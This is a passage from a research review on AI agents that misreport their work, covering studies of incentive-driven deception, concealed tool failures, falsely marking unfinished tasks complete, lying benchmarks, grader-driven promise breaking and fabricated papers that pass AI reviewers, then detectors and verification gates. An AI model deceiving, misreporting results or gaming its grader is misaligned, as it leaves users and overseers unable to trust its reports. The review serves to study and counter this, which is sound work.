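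These additions raised the rate of deceptive reports by an average of 42 percentage points across nine models and three kinds of task. In the tool-use tasks, incentives produced the highest rate for eight of the nine models. The opportunity to go unchecked raised the rate for every model. Both results would be expected if the models were spinning their reports deliberately.

Some of the additions were close to instructions, though. In one, a department required the agent to preserve the original conclusion without reopening the review, so an agent that hid contrary evidence may simply have been obeying. More inducements did not always produce more deception. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of inducements from one to four, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 59% to 19% and its refusal rate rose from 24% to 57%. The model may have recognised the four together as manipulation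 but remained susceptible to a single, ordinary-looking incentive.

Incentives also cannot explain the deception in the routine versions. In long tasks, the deception rate averaged 31% across the nine models and reached 58% for Claude Opus 5. Some of these agents may have lost track of facts they had seen much earlier. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) likewise found that agents hid tool failures without encouragement. For example, after a failed download, an agent could make up the file's contents, save them and report success.

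A threat may explain why an agent leaves work unfinished but not why its report omits that work. In one case from *AgentDecept* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some items to a Spotify account and remove others. It made the additions but abandoned the removals after seeing a notice that threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions. The agent may have hidden the unfinished work or lost track of it. Researchers could test this by stopping the run just before the report and asking a copy of the agent what remained to be done.

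### Asking the agent what it found

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is built around this kind of comparison. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is meant to convince someone else. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when it has no reason to lie.

Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model first answers a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. It then answers a neutral question about the same fact three times, plus two related questions if the answer is yes or no. An LLM judge extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares them. If the neutral answers disagree, the model has no settled belief and the example doesn't count as a lie. One of the six example types tests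 whether a model will make up statistics.

Lie rates for the ten models in the main comparison ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models are now old, but the pattern across them is still useful. Models trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), so ignorance does not explain the lies. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 84% of cases where it had clearly lied or told the truth.

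MASK excludes lies of omission by design, which limits its use for research papers. The true statement "gains of up to 2.1 points" would not count as a lie, and neither would leaving five seeds out of a paper.

Researchers could extend this approach by asking for a probability. In the earlier example of one positive result and two hidden nulls, the method being tested had a 67% chance of working given the positive result alone, but only 9% given all three results. Before an agent with these results writes its paper, researchers could copy the session and ask the copy how likely the method is to work. An answer near 9% would show that the agent had taken the nulls into account, so failure to notice could not explain their absence from the paper. An answer near 67% would suggest that the agent had not taken them into account. Because researchers question only the copy, they don't remind the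 original agent of the nulls.

A private answer can still mislead, because a model that is deceiving deliberately might repeat the same false claim in private. MASK includes examples that test whether a model will repeat an earlier lie.

### Flaws that agents noticed and left in

Many agents notice the problem. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent found a critical flaw during its own review and then reported its conclusion without revising it.

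In one run, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting heating and cooling loads with a neural network. The network had barely trained, with an R² (the share of variation it explained) of 0.076, although the agent noted that values above 0.6 are typical. In its self-review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but the abstract opened with the claim that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower than the network's. The agent could have retrained the network or added a basic baseline with one line of code.

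This agent noticed the flaw and wrote the criticism down where a reader could find it, so imitation fits better than deliberate spin or failure to notice. Abstracts usually announce a gain and reviews usually criticise, so an agent that copies each form separately can contradict itself. Fei and colleagues suggest instead that agents lack a "metacognitive loop" that would make them act on their own criticism, but they did not test either explanation. The review was also the last of six stages, and the runs had fixed limits on time and text, so some agents may have stopped before making a correction.

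The 82.5% comes from a judge that was also an AI agent. Its labels agreed fairly well with human labels on 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the researchers consider labels in this category less certain than others and do not report agreement separately for this category.

### A fresh copy of the same model

If a fresh copy of an agent finds a flaw that the original did not report, the original still may not have noticed it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions, presented either by the user in a new conversation or as part of the model's own earlier output. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it was part of their own earlier output.

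In a test on code, the ratings separated working from faulty patches almost perfectly in a new conversation (an AUC of 0.99), but less well when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same response (0.89). Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just leaked them. Extreme changes in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Letting models reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

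Position in the conversation mattered much more than knowledge of authorship, since telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. A model deliberately protecting its own work should have responded to that information.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they come from someone else. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this blind spot averages 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduces it by 89%, so the models could find most of these errors but did not check for them unprompted.

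A better fresh-copy test would therefore use two copies. One would receive the logs from a user, and the other would have them in the conversation as its own earlier work. If only the second missed the flaw, the position of the logs would explain the mistake, and researchers would not need to assume a motive.

### The test of direction

Careless errors should make a method look better than it is only about half the time, so a larger share of favorable errors might suggest a motive. *Heat and fraud* applied this test to people who earned more by reporting higher numbers. The numbers they reported were too high overall (p = 0.002), which calculation mistakes alone would not explain.

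Suppose auditors find 20 wrong numbers in agents' papers, and 17 of them make the proposed method look better than it is. If each error were equally likely to favor the method or count against it, 17 or more would favor it in 1,351 of the 1,048,576 equally likely patterns, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.001. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of errors that favor the method runs from 62% to 97%.

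This would be strong evidence against evenly spread carelessness, but imitation would produce the same result. In most published papers, the proposed method wins. A model that has learned this and has to fill in a missing number, or choose between two in its files, will tend to pick a number that makes the method win. It can do so without representing the true result as weak.

Failure to notice can also produce flattering errors. The bias that Khullar and colleagues measured would make an agent accept good numbers too easily. An agent that copies figures from its plan will overstate the work whenever the runs fall short of the plan. If a method does worse than the baseline, accidentally swapping their scores makes the method look better. If careless errors were flattering 75% of the time because most methods in the sample failed, 17 or more out of 20 errors would be flattering by chance 23%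 of the time.

Human errors show the same ambiguity. A 2011 study by Bakker and Wicherts, whose abstract appears in *more bad news the misreporting of statistical results in psychology journals* (2011), found errors in about 18% of reported statistical results, often in line with the researchers' expectations. *The Search for Significance*, which also examined psychology papers, concludes that authors tend to use their freedom to their advantage, "being aware of that or not".

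None of the large audits of agents' papers has reported how many errors made the results look better and how many made them look worse. The 47 misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled could be used for a first count. If all 47 had a clear direction and were independent, 30 flattering errors would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.04. In practice, more than 30 would be needed, because several errors may come from one paper and share a cause.

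Changing the incentive would make the test more informative about motive. If 17 of 20 errors favored the method when graders rewarded positive findings, but only 10 of 20 did when graders rewarded accuracy, the difference would have a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. We would have no reason to expect such a change if the agent were only imitating.

### What a model believes its grader wants

If a prompt announces a new incentive, a model may take it for a test and behave as it thinks the tester wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by changing the model's beliefs through further training. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

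They trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a behaviour f and the developer preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy showed the behaviour and calculated

R(grader wants f, developer wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, developer wants f),

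where R is the rate of f. A positive difference means that the model sided with the grader. Giving the two parties opposite preferences matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that the developer likes it too. The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models behave, so there was no behaviour in them to imitate.

In the test most relevant to honest reporting, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training.

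| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The later versions also sided more with the grader on coding style, while their choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

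This is the best evidence that a model's honesty can depend on the reward it expects, and that training can increase the dependence. It comes from a single training run of an older model and from short tasks, none of which involved writing a research paper. The extra training may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Researchers could apply the method directly by giving two copies of a research agent opposite beliefs about whether graders reward positive findings or accurate null results, then having both write up the same failed experiment.

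### What written reasoning can show

An agent's admission in a transcript shows only that it recognised the problem at that step. In the test by Owen and Bye, for example, Fable 5 admitted that it was fishing for better checkpoints. Eulig found that agents can be honest at one step and not at the next, so such an admission does not settle whether the spin was deliberate.

The absence of an admission is even weaker evidence. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts the model took such an action without any written reasoning about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt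 nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

Written reasoning can also reflect what a model thinks its evaluator wants to see. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the user and the grader as a test and sided with the user. From the transcript alone, researchers could not tell whether the model would do the same outside a test.

### Why the cause affects the remedy

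If agents spin results deliberately, developers need to change the incentives, for example by giving full credit for null results or having someone else rerun the experiments. Penalising the exaggerations that reviewers catch could backfire. Højmark and colleagues warn that training may only teach a reward-seeking model what its graders check, and an agent could learn to exaggerate in places reviewers don't check.

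Changing the rewards would do little about imitation, because the agent isn't responding to rewards. A different format might help, such as one that requires the agent to fill in a table of every completed run before it writes any prose. Developers could also change the papers that models learn from.

Neither change would help if the agent didn't notice the failure. That case needs a check that finds it, preferably done by a copy of the agent that reads the logs in a new conversation. If the agent has already found the flaw, as in most of Fei and colleagues' runs, another reviewer may only repeat the finding. Fei and colleagues suggest that the system could block the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim.

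## Automated detection of spin and unsupported claims

An automated detector can compare a claim only with the material it receives. The paper alone is enough to find numbers that contradict each other and conclusions that go beyond the reported results, but the detector also needs the run record to check whether a number came from the experiment the paper describes.

### Checking numbers against each other

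The oldest tools check arithmetic. Statcheck, written for psychology papers, finds each reported test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which reflect the amount of data) and its p-value. It recalculates the p-value from the first two and flags any mismatch. For example, if a paper reports t(28) = 1.90 and p = 0.034, statcheck flags the result because the two-sided p-value is 0.068, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. But 0.034 would be correct for a one-sided test. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* (2023) lists one-sided tests, misread text and corrections for multiple testing among the causes of false alarms, and its researchers checked every flag by hand.

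Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests contained at least one p-value that was inconsistent with its reported test statistic and degrees of freedom, and one in eight contained an error that may have changed the conclusion. Validation studies cited in *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (2023) found that statcheck detected more than 83% of inconsistencies and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of consistent results.

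The GRIM test checks whether a reported mean of whole numbers is possible given the sample size. *Tools of the data detective* (2025) gives the example of 25 people who rate their mood from 1 to 7, with a reported mean of 6.98. The ratings must add up to a whole number, and a total of 174 gives a mean of 6.96 while 175 gives 7.00, so 6.98 is impossible. With 25 people, a quarter of all two-decimal values are possible, so a mean invented at random would pass one time in four. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal value is possible, so the test can't detect any errors. *Statistical heartburn* (2017) could apply it to four papers on pizza eating because almost all of their samples were smaller than 100.

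The same arithmetic applies to a classifier's accuracy, since accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of test examples. On 60 examples, an accuracy of 84.2% is impossible, because 50 correct answers give 83.3% and 51 give 85.0%. But 84.2% is possible as an average over ten seeds, and most machine learning papers use test sets far too large for the method to work. Statcheck would also be of little use on papers that report accuracies without significance tests.

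Neither tool can detect a misattributed number, because a real score from another experiment is usually a perfectly possible score.

### Classifiers for spin

Spin classifiers come mostly from medicine, where researchers have defined spin in detail. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) summarises a common scheme that sorts spin into three groups. Authors can report results misleadingly, for example by leaving out an outcome that did not support the hypothesis. They can draw conclusions that the data don't support, such as a causal claim from a correlation. Or they can extend a result to patients the trial did not study.

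In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its categories, then had it label each abstract as containing possible or probable spin, or none. Perlis validated this method on 60 cancer-trial abstracts whose correct labels were known, with the model scoring each one four times. It was right in 230 of 240 cases (95.8%). It caught every abstract with spin, and its ten errors were all false alarms, a rate of about 9%.

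The 22 models tested by Yun and colleagues averaged 67% on these same abstracts, so a classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the model and perhaps on the prompt. The 240 scorings also came from a smaller number of abstracts. Only about 30 of the abstracts were free of spin, and the ten false alarms could have come from as few as three of them.

Perlis then ran the classifier on 663 abstracts from three leading psychiatry journals, and it flagged 296 (44.6%). If the false-alarm rate was 9% there too, the true share was about 39%, and roughly one flag in eight was wrong. If only 10% of abstracts in a literature had spin, almost half of the classifier's flags would be wrong. Perlis did not have people label the psychiatry abstracts, which included successful trials and meta-analyses as well as failed trials, so the error rate there could be quite different.

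Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked whether each trial met its main goal instead of labelling spin, because they think spin has no ground truth. Two people answered this question for 250 cancer trials and agreed on 97% of them. OpenAI's o1 model then answered it twice, first from the abstract's conclusions alone and then from the title and full abstract. If a trial looks successful from its conclusions but not from its full abstract, the conclusions are probably misleading.

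The model misclassified ten of the 104 unsuccessful trials. Six of the ten conclusions did not mention the main outcome, one stressed an improvement in a subgroup, and one mixed the main outcome with better secondary ones. The other two were false alarms. They stated clearly which treatment did better, but the model did not identify it as the comparison treatment. In ten randomly chosen trials that the model had classified correctly as unsuccessful, only one conclusion had a similar fault.

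The method probably misses most spin. It flagged about 10% of the unsuccessful trials, while the manual audits cited by Ajdovec and colleagues found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts for such trials, depending on the field. The samples differ, but the method can also miss conclusions that exaggerate a treatment's promise without making a reader think the trial succeeded.

The same comparison could work for agents' papers, and it would not need labelled examples of spin. A model would read only the abstract and judge whether the proposed method beat the baseline, then judge again from the results tables. If its answer changed, a person would read the paper.

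Ajdovec and colleagues studied outcome switching, in which authors replace the planned main outcome with a better-looking one. A detector must decide whether the planned and reported outcomes are the same, which often takes medical knowledge. "Glycaemic control" counts as a match for a planned measurement of HbA1c, a marker of blood sugar, but "systolic blood pressure" does not match "blood pressure" because it covers only part of it. A vote among three small open models was right for 90% of 2,496 pairs, but always answering "different" would have been right for 79%. The models also missed 21% of the true matches, so a tool built on them could wrongly flag about one honest paper in five. Older models trained specifically for the task did better. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models, so the result is a poor guide to what those could do.

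For an AI research agent, the equivalent of the planned outcome is the plan it wrote before running anything, so this kind of check needs at least one document besides the paper.

Claim-verification datasets also use outside evidence. They pair claims with reference texts, and a model judges whether the text supports the claim. SciFact, one of the best known, uses the abstracts of published papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that such tests assume someone has already collected the relevant evidence. A model that does well on SciFact might find an agent's mistakes about earlier research, but published abstracts can't confirm a result the agent has just obtained.

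### AI reviewers and invented experiments

AI reviewers also usually judge only the paper. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested these reviewers on papers with no experiments behind them. They gave GPT-5 a topic and a strategy for making the paper persuasive, and it invented data, drew figures from them and wrote the paper. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, scored each paper out of ten, and the researchers averaged the scores.

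They set two pass marks using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The stricter mark (7) gave an acceptance rate closest to the conference's 32%. The looser mark (6.67) was the score above which a paper had an estimated 50% chance of being accepted by people.

| Strategy | Accepted at the stricter mark | Accepted at the looser mark | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
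|---|---|---|---|
| Claim extraordinary gains | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Choose weak comparisons and leave out the variance | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Add precise p-values, error bars and ablations | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| Polish the presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| Include a proof with a hidden gap | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| All five together | 52% | 69% | 52% |

At the stricter threshold, papers with extraordinary fabricated gains passed about twice as often as real submissions. The widely quoted 82% is the pass rate for the same strategy at the looser threshold.

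The reviewers often raised integrity concerns about a paper and still recommended acceptance. Depending on the strategy, o3 gave acceptance-level scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged. For o4-mini the range was 50% to 100%, but it flagged so few papers that each percentage is based on a handful of cases.

Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to look for fabrication in 50 invented papers and 50 real submissions. The share of papers that drew a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptance at the stricter mark also rose, from 28% to 44%. These figures don't separate real papers from invented ones, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. o3 detected fabrication better than chance, with an accuracy of 67%. It caught 82% of the invented papers but wrongly flagged 45% of the real ones. The other two models were right 46% and 50% of the time. When asked to detect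 fabrication without writing a review, the models were between 45% and 57% accurate.

The study shows that these reviewers could not reliably recognise invented experiments. It does not show how much the invention raised the papers' scores, because Jiang and colleagues did not include honest papers by GPT-5, which might also have scored well because of their polish. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which changing only a paper's rhetoric changed the scores that AI reviewers gave it. The three reviewers in the study by Jiang and colleagues are also old models, and each read the paper once without tools. A stronger model might find more contradictions, but invented results can be consistent with each other.

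### Tracing a number to the run that produced it

Access to the run record allows a more direct check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in their audit that most unsupported numbers did appear somewhere in the agent's files, so searching the files for a number would not catch them. They therefore wrote a checker that also tests whether the number belongs to the right result. The checker is an ordinary program that doesn't use a language model.

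The checker collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits. It also collects the words around the number, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It then collects every recorded value from the agent's result files, with the words that label it, such as a column header or file name. It doesn't take recorded values from the paper's text, the code or the agent's notes, because a number written there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

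The first step is to find recorded values that round to the reported number. A recorded value u matches a reported number v with d decimal places if

|u − v| ≤ ½ · 10^(−d).

For percentages, the checker also tries 100 times the recorded value, so 8.04% matches 0.0804.

In the second step, the checker scores how well the labels fit. If C is the set of content words around the claim and E is the set attached to the recorded value, the score is

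s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|).

The score's numerator counts the words that the text around a claim shares with the label of a recorded value, and its denominator lowers the score of long, general labels that overlap with almost anything. The checker keeps the highest-scoring match and requires a score of at least 0.12. For example, if the text around the claim has 20 content words, the label has eight, and they share three, there are 25 different words in total. The score is then 3 / (5 × 4.47) = 0.13, just above the minimum. With two shared words, it would be 0.09, and the checker would reject the match.

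The third step guards against coincidence. The checker changes the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place, in both directions, and scores these ten decoys in the same way. It then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys scoring at least as high as the real number) / (1 + number of decoys),

and certifies the number only if p is at most 0.1. With ten decoys the lowest possible value is 1/11, or 0.09, so the real number has to outscore every decoy.

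Alfaqeeh and colleagues give two worked examples. One paper reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two recorded values matched, and the better match was 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", which differs from the reported number by 0.00003, within the allowed 0.00005. This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. The other paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder that worked on raw sensor data. This number matched 24 recorded values, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. Human annotators agreed with both decisions, although the second score was only just below the threshold.

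### How the checker compares with a language model

The researchers fixed these thresholds before anyone labelled a claim. Annotators who did not know the checker's verdicts then judged 211 reported results from the agents' papers, finding 158 supported and 53 unsupported. Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 were supported, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%).

Claude Opus 5.5 was also asked to label each claim, using the annotators' guide, the passage from the paper and the three best matches from the files.

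| Method | Supported numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 |
| Checker | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 150 | 19 |

All 19 numbers that Claude wrongly accepted were in the files but belonged to something else. Claude made nearly three times as many wrong acceptances as the checker, but it also accepted about twice as many numbers overall, so a number accepted by Claude was about as likely to be supported as one accepted by the checker (89% against 92%). The difference matters more to an auditor who wants to catch misattributed numbers, because Claude accepted 36% of the unsupported numbers and the checker only 13%.

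The two methods work well together. Of the 129 claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of these were supported. However, Claude depended on the checker to find candidate matches.

Each step of the checker guards against a different mistake. The context score contributed most to reducing misattribution, raising precision from 77% to 92%. The decoy test did not improve precision on the labelled claims, but it reduced the share of deliberately altered numbers that passed the checker from 19% to 1.3%. The test would therefore matter most if an agent invented numbers, which was rare in this sample.

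The checker skips whole numbers because most are counts, settings or years. One paper in the benchmark reports using ten seeds when the agent had run nine, and the checker would never examine that number.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker failed to certify 126 of the 211 numbers, but the annotators judged 80 of those to be supported, so treating every uncertified number as false would have been wrong 63% of the time. The labelled sample overrepresented certified numbers. After adjusting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the checker certifies only about a third of the supported numbers in a paper (34% on the held-out test papers).

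They examined 37 supported numbers that the method missed. In 13 cases, it found the right value but the score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and its other words reduced the overlap. In six, the files contained many similar results with similar labels, so the decoys scored just as well. In the remaining 18, some other recorded value scored higher than the true source.

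A number can also be correct without appearing in any file. In the experiment with the training penalty, the agent might save eight accuracy differences and calculate their average while writing. The average of 0.1 points would then have no recorded source, although anyone could recompute it.

Comparisons between agents need the same caution. The checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, and between 8% and 17% in those of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how well the agents' numbers can be traced, not to how easy their files are to match, because the checker certified about half of the supported numbers from both GPT-5.6-Sol and the other agents. But GPT-6-Astra's figures don't fit that rate. If 92% of its certified numbers were right, the checker certified and correctly traced 70% of all its numbers,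 and therefore at least 70% of its supported ones. The estimate is rough, since it comes from only four papers with 113 numbers. Clear labels in the agent's files, or fewer numbers per sentence, probably explain part of its lead.

Claude Opus 5.5's low certification rate is ambiguous. The checker certified only 14% of the agent's numbers, although 99% of them occurred somewhere in its files, and the benchmark's judge rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's. The judge examined only a few headline numbers per paper, and Claude may have been less careful with the rest. When the researchers read 14 of the uncertified claims, they found some supported numbers that the checker had missed in crowded sentences and some values that no file contained. Labelling a larger sample of this agent's numbers would show whether checker errors or unsupported numbers account for more of the uncertified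 claims.

### Looking for selection in the logs

Neither the checker nor a verifier like Claude looks for results that the paper leaves out. Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could find such omissions and other methodological faults. They collected research projects by Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2, half with a known fault and half without. The faults were badly chosen benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics, post-hoc selection of results, and undisclosed changes to the data. In the first condition, the model received the task, the finished paper and a set of rules for spotting one kind of fault. In the second, it also received the logs and code.

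The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when given only the paper (guessing would give 50%) and 81.5% of the time when also given the logs and code. Both figures were lower in an earlier version of the test, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor and covered only four kinds of fault.

Luo and colleagues broke down the results of the earlier version by type of fault. For post-hoc selection, which is closest to selective reporting, the auditor caught 32% of the affected projects from the paper alone and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. With logs and code it caught 67%, but the false alarm rate stayed about the same, at 27%.

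Suppose that, outside a balanced test, 10% of papers involve post-hoc selection. At these rates, a flag based on the paper alone would raise the probability that a paper has this fault from 10% to about 12%, and a flag based on the full record would raise it to about 22%. Because nearly four in five papers flagged from the full record would still be free of the fault, the auditor could help people decide which papers to inspect but could not settle a case by itself. The newer auditor is more accurate overall and may do better on this fault too.

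The test may also have been easier than a real audit. The auditor was told which fault to look for, and some of the faults were artificial. For example, the researchers simulated leaked test data by changing a project's code to include the test data in the training data, then editing the logs to match. An agent that leaked data by accident might leave subtler signs. Luo and colleagues describe their auditor as a set of guided prompts for known faults and warn that it may miss new or deliberately hidden ones, particularly if the logs contain no sign of them.

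### Deleted runs and misleading prose

The penalty experiment shows which faults each kind of detector could find. The agent trained a small classifier with and without the penalty, and the penalty made almost no difference on average.

| Fault in the paper | Paper alone | Numbers traced to the files | Audit of logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented average gain of 1.8 points over twenty seeds | Looks normal | Probably finds no suitable source | Can find that the agent used only ten seeds |
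| The larger classifier's 84.2% reported for the small one | Looks normal | Finds a source, and may miss that it is the wrong classifier | Can find the mismatch |
| Only the three best-looking seeds reported | Looks normal | Traces the scores to real runs | Can find the other five pairs if their logs survive |
| "Gains of up to 2.1 points" | Can notice the wording if the paper also gives the average | Traces 2.1 to a real run | Can compare the wording with all eight pairs |

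If the agent deleted the five other pairs, or never logged them, the third fault would pass every check in the table, because the remaining files would be the same as those of an honest agent that had run three seeds. Someone with outside information might still notice, for example if the bill for computing time covered ten pairs of runs but the record showed only three. Otherwise, detection depends on a log that the agent cannot edit, and on the agent doing all its work where that log can record it.

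Prose can mislead even when the evidence is complete. A paper could have every number certified and still call a negligible gain promising. The checker tests where numbers came from, not whether the sentence around them is fair or the experiment was sound. Spin classifiers examine the wording, but Perlis, Koechli and colleagues and Ajdovec and colleagues tested theirs only on medical research. Clinical trials usually name one main outcome in advance, which a detector can compare with the conclusion. Many machine learning papers report several datasets and measures without naming a main one, so it would be harder for a classifier to identify which result the abstract should have led with.

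A detector for agents' papers could combine the two approaches by listing every completed run on the relevant measure, then asking a language model whether the abstract's claim follows from that list. It may matter whether the model reads the runs or the abstract first, since the models that Yun and colleagues tested rated treatments more favourably after reading abstracts with spin, even when they could recognise spin if asked. The model could therefore write down its own conclusion from the runs before reading the abstract, then compare that conclusion with the agent's claim.

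## Which measures make agents report what failed

A detector can't recover a run that the agent never recorded, so researchers have also tried to make agents report more honestly. They have tested instructions, report templates, automatic checks and changes to training. Most of these tests concern failed or unfinished work, such as a crashed program, and few concern null results. Other measures, including registers of planned runs and credit for null results, are mostly still proposals.

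### Instructions and report templates

The simplest measure is to instruct agents to disclose failures. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, wrote 100 short tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example because a test program had crashed. Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions. The first set was to give an accurate and helpful answer. The second added that the model must disclose the limitation and claim nothing it had not observed. The third required four labelled fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. People labelled all 3,600 answers.

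| Outcome | Ordinary instructions | Transparency instruction | Four required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful answer | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

With the four-field template, no model made false claims in more than 2% of its answers. But every task contained a failure, so a model that always reported a limitation would also have scored well. Zhu and colleagues had no matching tasks in which the tool worked, so they could not measure how often the template leads to false reports of failure. The first three models they tested made almost no false claims under ordinary instructions unless the user forced a choice or wanted the failure concealed, so the template may have worked mainly by helping models resist pressure from the user.

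A template did much worse when the model had to notice the problem itself. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs in which an agent never received the results of its second, broader query, the only one that could answer the user's question. The model had to answer and fill in a structured record. One version had only a list of findings, while a longer version added a section for anything unresolved. The longer version raised the share of records that mentioned the missing results from 5% to 29%, but in 71% of the longer records, the model declared that nothing was unresolved.

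The model filled in the record as a formality, because it could find the gap. When Rocchia asked it directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs in a preliminary check. The record also disclosed nothing that the answer had left out. In a repeat of the experiment, 30 answers mentioned the gap and 70 omitted it, and each record matched its answer. Rocchia recommends checking the log whenever a model states that nothing is unresolved, because a program can find any call in the log that never returned.

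Adding the sentence "Be honest in your response" changed the answers more than the template did. The share that omitted the gap fell from 73% to 9%, but 83% of the answers mentioned the gap only as a caveat and still drew a conclusion from the old data. The equivalent in a research paper would be a favourable abstract with the failed test reported only in the limitations section.

Rocchia also made a matching set of logs in which the query did return data. Neither the template nor the honesty sentence led to any false reports of missing data on these logs. The study covers only one model and one kind of gap. Rocchia also wrote the template being tested, although the result was not favorable to it.

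Requests for disclosure seem to do less in longer tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. The agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The study had no condition without the request, so the request's effect is unknown, but it did not produce reliable disclosure.

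Instructions could help most when an agent spins results by imitation, since they tell it what kind of report to write. They don't change the agent's rewards, so an agent that spins results deliberately has little reason to stop. *Trilemma* (2026) tested agents acting as employees who had a goal and confidential information, and found that one sentence asking for honesty did not resolve the conflict between these and honesty. In its main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false and made it anyway. Eighteen of them had first reasoned their way out of the doubt.

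### Checks that block unsupported claims

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) placed two automatic gates between an agent and its report. Before a run, an approval gate checks that the agent's plan names a run identifier, the files the run will produce and the measures it will record. After the run, a verification gate looks up the run in MLflow, a program that stores records of experiments, and checks that the run finished and the files exist. If the plan requires particular measures, the gate also checks that their values are within an allowed range.

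Chen gave the same eight tasks, such as training an image model, to three versions of the system, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Version | Result on eight tasks | Reported rate of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for self-criticism, no gates | Claimed success on all eight, with verifiable evidence for none | 100% |
| Verification gate only | Two tasks failed verification | 25% |
| Both gates | Seven passed, and the approval gate blocked one | 0% |

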